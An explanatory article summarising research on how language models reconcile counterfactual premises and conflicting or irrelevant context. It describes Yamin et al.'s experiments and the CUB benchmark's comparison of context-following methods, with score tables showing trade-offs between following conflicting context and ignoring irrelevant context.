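In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask models to accept one false premise and keep the rest of their knowledge. The table shows how two simple strategies would answer three of the paper's example questions.

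| Question | Right answer | Copying the country in the premise | Ignoring the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | Italy | Italy | France |
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain | French |
| If New York were in Canada, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in? | France | Canada | France |

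A model can answer the first question by copying, although the question seems to require knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The answer to the second isn't in the prompt, so the model has to combine the premise with what it knows about Spain. The third requires recognizing that the premise is irrelevant. Neither strategy gets all three right. The word "if" also makes clear that the model should accept the premise for the sake of argument, so doubting the premise is no reason to ignore it.

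Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where guessing would score 50%. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, both models scored at least 90%. When the premise added something new, such as a claim that heavy rain makes a boy named Timmy eat vegetables, they scored between 60% and 75% on whether rain improves Timmy's health. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, they scored close to 50%. GPT-5 was almost perfect when the premise was irrelevant.

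Some of these errors may come from the questions. In one example, the premise is that heavy rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer is apparently yes, but someone could accept the premise and still think that heavy rain harms cacti. Language models also generated the chains of events. There are no results for the leading models of late 2026.

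A second experiment avoided ambiguous questions by using facts about an invented world. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on these facts until the models could combine two of them to answer a new question. They then trained the models further on equal numbers of the three kinds of question in the table. The models quickly learned to repeat the name in the premise, which gave them high accuracy on questions of the first kind. They never did well on questions with irrelevant premises.

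A test made up of questions like the first would have shown rapid progress. The task was learnable, however. When Yamin and colleagues included such questions in the original training, accuracy approached 100% on even the hardest of the three kinds.

### Does more following do harm elsewhere?

A method can raise scores on conflicting documents by making a model copy whatever it sees. To detect this, Hagström and colleagues included irrelevant contexts in CUB, the benchmark mentioned earlier, which compares seven methods on up to nine models. With an irrelevant context, a model should give the same answer it would give with no context. These are the scores, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, the set of simple sentences made from templates:

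| Method | Agreeing | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 36.0 | 79.0 |
| Switching off attention heads linked to memory | 97.8 | 96.3 | 16.7 |
| Choosing a better prompt | 100.0 | 97.8 | 81.3 |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 94.7 | 2.3 | 92.7 |

Switching off the heads made the model follow almost every conflicting context, but it also stopped the model from giving its own answer when the context was irrelevant. Adaptive contrastive decoding, which adjusts how much the context affects the model's word probabilities, did the reverse. A test with only conflicting contexts would have ranked the first method far above the second.

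The better prompt did no such harm here. The original prompt contained only a sentence to complete, with no instructions, so some of the low score on conflicts may reflect an unclear task. But in the instruction-tuned version of the same model, a better prompt lowered the score on irrelevant contexts from 84.5% to 35.3% while raising the score on conflicts from 25.9% to 98.6%.

Gains were also smaller on more realistic material. With questions that people had typed into Google, switching off the heads slightly reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on conflicts, from 65.6% to 63.6%. Adaptive contrastive decoding still involved a trade-off, raising the score on irrelevant contexts from 25.3% to 41.9% and lowering the score on conflicts to 59.9%. Averaged over models and types of context, the methods had almost no overall effect on these questions or on the fact-checking claims in DRUID. (Only about 17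 of the DRUID examples had irrelevant contexts, so they say little about that kind of harm.)

Tests that use only conflicting contexts can mislead. On CounterFact, Cohere's Command A, with no special method applied, followed 100% of the conflicting contexts, but it gave its own answer only 4.1% of the time when the context was an unrelated fact. It was probably repeating a name from the context in both cases.

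Adding a separate step that judged whether the context was relevant raised Command A's score on irrelevant contexts to 99.9% but reduced its score on conflicting ones to 39.1%. Hagström and colleagues found that models often judged a context irrelevant because it contradicted what they knew, even though they were prompted to ignore their own knowledge. The models must have read these contexts to detect the contradiction.
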